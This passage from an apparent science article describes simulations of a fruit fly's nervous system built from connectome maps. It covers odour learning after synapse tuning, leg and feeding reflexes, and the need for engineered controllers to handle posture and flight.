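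Their model also learned to avoid a smell after a simulated dopamine signal weakened some of its synapses. At first the signal worked just as well without the smell, because about two-thirds of the cells that should respond to particular smells were active all the time. The model learned to associate the signal with the smell only after the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent. With that change, the team was partly fitting the model rather than only copying the fly's nervous system.

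Muñoz Arias also simulated a female and a male fly from the two available maps of a complete fly nervous system, without the odour rule. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar. Both resisted a push on a leg joint, and this reflex still appeared in 39 of 40 tests in which springs, motors or different artificial muscles moved the legs. But the wiring alone could not hold the body up, co-ordinate six legs or keep the fly level in the air. Each task required an engineered controller, which signals from the brain could direct.

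The leg reflex is a small feedback loop in which sensors at the joint activate the motor neurons that oppose the movement. When Muñoz Arias swapped the directions the sensors responded to, the effect reversed. The model could not correct this because its connections were fixed, whereas Ashby's homeostat could have searched for a new setting.
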